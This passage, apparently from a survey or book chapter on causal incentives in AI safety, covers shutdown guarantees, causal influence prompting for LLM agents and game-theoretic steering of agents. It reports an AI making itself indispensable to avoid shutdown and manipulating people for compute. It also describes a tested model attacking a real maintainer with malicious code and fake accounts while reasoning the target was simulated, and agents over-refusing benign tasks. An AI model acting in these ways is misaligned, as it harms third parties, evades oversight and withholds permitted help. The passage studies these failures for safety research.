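The proof divides the situations the human might face into two groups. When continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient system complies, so the result is as good as shutdown. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The system therefore does at least as well on average as one that always shuts down, and caution ensures that always shutting down is no worse than 0 on average.

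Caution is required because a system could otherwise make itself indispensable, for instance by taking over a power grid so that switching it off would cause a blackout. A vigilant human would then rightly leave it running.

The chatbot in the last row does as much good as the one in the first, but by ignoring the user. If the user came to care mainly about being obeyed, the chatbot would score −1, which is worse than shutting it down. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are exactly what protects a person against such changes of mind, as long as they don't make the person less vigilant.

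The guarantee still allows some manipulation. A system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant human would let it continue if the benefits outweighed the harm.

Removing an agent's incentive to influence whether a human shuts it down does not ensure that the human stays vigilant. One method, causal indifference, has the agent plan for both instructions, to shut down or to stay on, while ignoring its own effect on which one it receives. This path-specific objective gives the agent no reason to trick the human into leaving it on, but it also gives the agent no reason to tell the human about a danger that would justify switching it off.

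Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises reward subject to all three conditions. But vigilance and caution both depend on what is really good for the human. A designer who could specify that could have the system maximise it directly, and would have much less need of an off switch. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or favouring actions that are small and reversible. Their proof, however, requires vigilance to hold with certainty, and they leave open how close any of these methods comes to that.

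### Influence through other agents' policies

Everitt and colleagues' graph test covers one agent making one decision, and treats everyone else as part of the environment. Carey warns that this can miss incentives. If other agents observe an agent's policy and respond to it, the policies can influence each other through paths missing from the original graph.

A diagram of one day can miss a recommender's incentive to influence publishers. Suppose publishers write their articles each morning, before the recommender chooses what to show. The diagram has no arrow from the recommender's choice to the articles, so the test does not detect an incentive. But publishers study which articles the recommender favours and write more like them. If outraged articles earn more clicks, the recommender gains from a policy that leads publishers to write them. The job-market game contained the same kind of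 link, since firms' hiring policies depended on which workers chose to study.

Adding the policies to the graph would reveal the path. The designer could then score the recommender as if publishers had kept to a default policy, but finding that default would require a model of how publishers choose what to write. Modelling the other agents can also rule out incentives, because agents that respond optimally to one another will not behave in every way the graph allows. Carey leaves a full analysis of incentives among several agents to future work.

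## Does reasoning about its effects make an agent safer?

Causal reasoning can make an agent more or less safe. It can help the agent foresee and avoid harm, but also predict how others will respond and manipulate them, as the opponent-shaping agents did when they exploited naive learners. Similarly, a model of how publishers respond would help a designer restrain a recommender, but the recommender could also use it to influence publishers.

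### An agent that draws its own influence diagram

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, test the hopeful claim. Their method, causal influence prompting (CIP), has a language-model agent draw an influence diagram of its own task and consult it before acting:

1. The model receives the user's instruction and a list of the actions it can take. It builds the diagram by calling functions that add a node or an arrow. The prompt tells it to label each utility node as a matter of helpfulness or of safety, and a checking function looks for errors such as loops.
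2. The system converts the diagram to text and puts it at the start of the agent's prompt. Before each action, the agent has to find the node that matches its current stage and work out from the arrows how to act more safely and helpfully.
3. After each action, the model can revise the diagram to fit what it has just observed. The agent then returns to step 2.

In one test, a user asked an agent running on GPT-4o to share a phone's latest message, which contained a verification code. With CIP, the diagram included a node for privacy violations, and the agent asked for the user's consent. With an earlier safety prompt, which tells the agent to list the risks before it acts, the agent noted that it should not share sensitive information but shared the message anyway.

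Hahm and colleagues tested their method on three benchmarks, comparing it with a basic prompt and with the best existing safety prompt for each benchmark. MobileSafetyBench has agents operate a simulated Android phone, with 35 low-risk tasks, 35 high-risk tasks and another 10 in which a message or post contains planted instructions. RedCode-Exec has 4,050 cases of harmful code that an agent should refuse to write or run. AgentHarm has 176 harmful requests and 176 benign ones.

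With GPT-4o, CIP raised the refusal rate on high-risk phone tasks from about 26% under the existing safety prompt to 80%, and on AgentHarm from about 74% to 87%. The next table gives the other main results, each as a change from the existing safety prompt to CIP. The last column is for AgentHarm requests with an added instruction never to refuse.

| Model | Harmful code refused | Harmful code that achieved its aim | Planted instructions resisted (of 10) | Requests refused despite the added text |
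|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% → 47% | 54% → 42% | 1 → 7 | 51% → 74% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 26% → 48% | 46% → 34% | 0 → 1 | 6% → 10% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 42% → 51% | 43% → 37% | 7 → 10 | 51% → 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22% → 35% | 60% → 52% | 3 → 3 | 0.6% → 1.1% |

CIP helped in nearly every case, but a lot of harm remained. It also depends on the model that draws the diagram. Gemini and Qwen sometimes copied planted instructions into the diagram as new nodes, which made it misleading. All four models date from 2024, and the gains could be quite different with current models.

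An agent that refused everything would get a perfect refusal rate, so the effect on harmless tasks matters too. The paper's introduction reports no noticeable side effects on the phone tasks, but its results section reports that GPT-4o and Claude completed up to 14% fewer of the low-risk ones. This was mainly because they asked permission before reading text messages, even when the user had told them to look something up there. Scores on AgentHarm's benign requests fell as well. Many of these, such as buying distilled water on the dark web, resemble harmful requests, and Hahm and colleagues regard refusing them as appropriate, though a user with a legitimate request would probably disagree.

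Most of the gain on the phone tasks came from revising the diagram. GPT-4o refused 28 of the 35 high-risk tasks with revision and 13 without it, compared with about 9 under the older safety prompt. Revision also raised its success on low-risk tasks from 49% to 60%. The danger in phone tasks often appears only partway through, as when a user tells the agent to follow a friend's suggestion and the messages turn out to be about planning a theft. In RedCode-Exec, the danger is in the code from the start, and revision raised refusals by only half a percentage point.

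It is less clear how much the causal arrows contributed. The older safety prompt also makes agents list risks, so CIP must add something beyond a reminder about danger. But CIP also costs about three times as much per action and makes the agent keep notes on safety throughout the task. (On RedCode-Exec, having a cheaper model draw the diagram halved the cost and barely changed the results.) A more direct test would give a second agent the same notes, revised equally often, as a plain list without arrows.

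### Knowing about a harm without acting on it

The agent that shared the verification code had already identified the risk. A more serious case occurred in July 2026, while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model was supposed to attack a simulated network, but it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

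Fake accounts are useful only if the maintainer gives in to pressure, so the plan relied on predicting how a person would respond. But the model had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise, so perhaps it didn't know that it was attacking a real person.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation in a simulated copy of the incident. They took the model's summary of its earlier work, as it stood just before the attack, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

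Adding facts about the victim changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it attacked in every run. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, the attacks fell to 3 of 25 runs.

An agent can evidently recognize an effect of its actions without that changing what it does. The answers came from separate questioning, so they don't show what the model believed while it was attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasoning models wrote as they worked. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

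Reasoning about effects did not always help, and it often came with statements that the targets were simulated. When asked directly whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning". If they are right, asking a model to reason more about its effects could lead it to make better excuses for harmful actions rather than avoid them.

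Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. But when the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap between their answers and actions was clear in only three, all from Anthropic. The newer Claude models attacked less, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so it is hard to tell whether they had become safer. All of these experiments used simulated cybersecurity tasks, so results might differ for other kinds of work.

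Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios and examined why some runs stopped short of an attack. Five of the models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside their task. Mythos 5 and two others mostly cited practical obstacles. Foresight restrained those three mostly because they expected an attack to fail, so they might well attack more often where attacking is easier.

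CIP supplies predictions, but its prompt also makes the agent list safety as one of its goals. That may be why CIP worked better than a list of risks. But the CIP experiments used much weaker models and shorter tasks, so they are weak evidence about whether a diagram would have stopped Mythos 5.

### Steering a team through one agent

A designer can also do the causal reasoning and use the agents' responses to one another to get a better outcome. In targeted intervention, the designer guides one agent and relies on the rest of the team to adapt. Path-specific objectives, by contrast, remove an agent's reason to influence others.

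Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with two companies whose robots share a warehouse. Each company can organise its robots to save space or to move goods quickly. Each gets 9 if both save space and 5 if both choose speed. If they differ, the one that saves space gets 3 and the other gets 6. Saving space together and choosing speed together are both equilibria. Companies that both start with speed may stay there, because neither gains by switching alone.

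Suppose the designer pays company A a bonus of more than 2 for saving space. Company A then prefers to save space even if it expects B to choose speed, since 3 plus the bonus is more than 5. If B knows this, its best response is to save space too, because it then gets 9 instead of 6. The designer moves both companies to the better equilibrium by paying only A.

The guidance doesn't have to work every time. If A saves space with probability r, B expects 9r + 3(1 − r) from saving space and 6r + 5(1 − r) from choosing speed, so saving space is better for B whenever r is above 0.4. But B has to know about the change. If the designer pays A secretly, B continues to choose speed, and A's payoff before the bonus falls from 5 to 3.

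Liu and colleagues call their version a pre-strategy intervention, which is another name for a pre-policy intervention. They add a new parent to one agent's decision, a learned module that sends the agent a guidance signal. The designer wants the guidance g that makes a target score u* most likely, where the score U combines the team's task with an extra goal:

P(U = u* | do(g)) = Σ_π P(U = u* | π) × P(π | do(g))

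Here π is a set of policies that the team might settle on, and the guidance changes how likely the team is to settle on each one. Liu and colleagues prove that a best form of guidance exists under some technical conditions. They also prove that some guidance does no harm, which is trivial because the designer can always leave the agent alone. Neither result guarantees an improvement.

They also argue from the graph that guiding one agent makes learning easier. Without guidance, the agents' policies depend on each other in a loop, as in the job-market game. With guidance, they draw only the teammates' policies as depending on the guided agent's. In the warehouse, whether the loop disappears also seems to depend on how strong the guidance is. With a bonus of only 1, A would still choose speed if it expected B to do so, by 5 to 4, and the loop would remain.

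### Navigation and Hanabi

Liu and colleagues tested the method in two simulated team games, with five training runs for each result. In the first, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. The guided agent got an extra reward for approaching a particular landmark, such as the one farthest from its teammates. The second was the two-player version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give each other a limited number of hints. The guided player got an extra reward for giving hints that stop a partner from discarding a 5, a convention among human players. Each colour has only one 5, so discarding it lowers the team's maximum possible score.

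In both games, guiding one agent gave better results on the main task than two earlier methods, LIIR and LAIES, which give every agent an extra reward. But only the guided team was given a human-chosen goal. Liu and colleagues also used only one of LAIES's two components, because the other needs information about every agent's actions during training. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from guiding one agent instead of all of them.

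A better comparison is with a system that guides every agent with the same kind of module. That system did about as well on the main task but often missed the extra goal. Liu and colleagues say this is because it is hard to give several agents goals that don't conflict.

Another comparison removed the module but kept the guided agent's extra reward. The team still achieved the extra goal but did worse on the main task, so the module seems to help an agent pursue the extra goal without neglecting the main task. Guidance also helped agents that learn separately. In the navigation game, guided agents of this kind completed the task about as well as agents trained together by a standard method, and in Hanabi they did as well or better.

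All the agents in these experiments shared the goal of team success, and the extra goal didn't conflict with the task. Rival companies' agents might respond to guidance quite differently. The designer also chose which agent to guide and had to know beforehand how the agents affect one another. Anyone who gains control of one agent could also use this kind of influence, whatever their purpose.

### Taxes and rewards

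A designer who can change the rules can tax or reward agents instead of guiding one of them. In Mishra and colleagues' framework, a tax fixes the mechanism variable for an agent's payoff. Agents who know about the tax choose their policies from an equilibrium of the new game, while agents who don't know keep their old policies.

In another version of the prisoner's dilemma, a sadistic designer wants Alice and Bob to spend as long as possible in jail. If the designer raises the sentence for mutual defection from two years each to three, the total rises from four years to six. It makes no difference whether the prisoners know about the change, because defecting is still their best choice.

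Knowledge matters when a tax is meant to change behaviour. Suppose a kinder designer adds extra years to the sentence of anyone who defects, and the prisoners don't choose at random:

| Extra years for defecting | Total sentence if both know | Total sentence if neither knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 or 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |

If the designer announces a penalty of four extra years for defecting, each prisoner does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so both cooperate and nobody serves the extra time. If the announced penalty is two extra years, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium but mutual defection remains one, so the designer can't predict which will follow. A secret penalty can't influence the prisoners' choices, so it only adds to their sentences. The largest penalty in the table is therefore the best choice if the designer announces it, but the worst if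 the prisoners don't know about it.

### Commitments

An agent can also change what others do by committing to a policy before they choose theirs. In a causal game, this is an intervention that fixes the agent's own policy. The others then respond to the fixed policy, and working out their responses is easier than solving a game in which everyone's policy depends on everyone else's.

Mishra and colleagues take an example from earlier work on commitment. A leader chooses top or bottom, and a follower chooses left or right without seeing the leader's move. The payoffs are (leader, follower):

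| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower expects top and chooses left, so the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If the leader instead gives up top by committing to bottom, and the follower knows this, the follower does better by choosing right. The leader's payoff then rises to 3 and the follower's to 2.

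The leader can do even better by committing to a random choice. If it plays top with probability p, the follower gets p by choosing left and 2(1 − p) by choosing right. The follower prefers right when p is below 2/3, and the leader then gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p.

| Leader's commitment | Follower's choice | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left | 2 | 1 |
| Always bottom | Right | 3 | 2 |
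| Top half the time | Right | 3.5 | 1 |
| Top two thirds of the time | Right | 3.67 | 0.67 |
| Always bottom, kept secret | Left | 1 | 0 |

At exactly 2/3, the follower is indifferent, so the leader must either rely on the follower to play right or play top slightly less often. Mishra and colleagues list the leader's payoff in the last row as 2, but it is 1 under the payoffs they define. The follower still expects top, so the leader gains nothing by giving up its best move.

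Each increase in p raises the leader's payoff by half as much as it lowers the follower's. Once p is above 1/2, the follower is worse off than if the leader had made no commitment, yet choosing right is still its best response. A leader that predicts the follower perfectly and maximizes only its own payoff will choose a p of about 2/3. A leader that maximizes the total payoff will always play bottom. Both leaders use the same causal model and make the same predictions about the follower.
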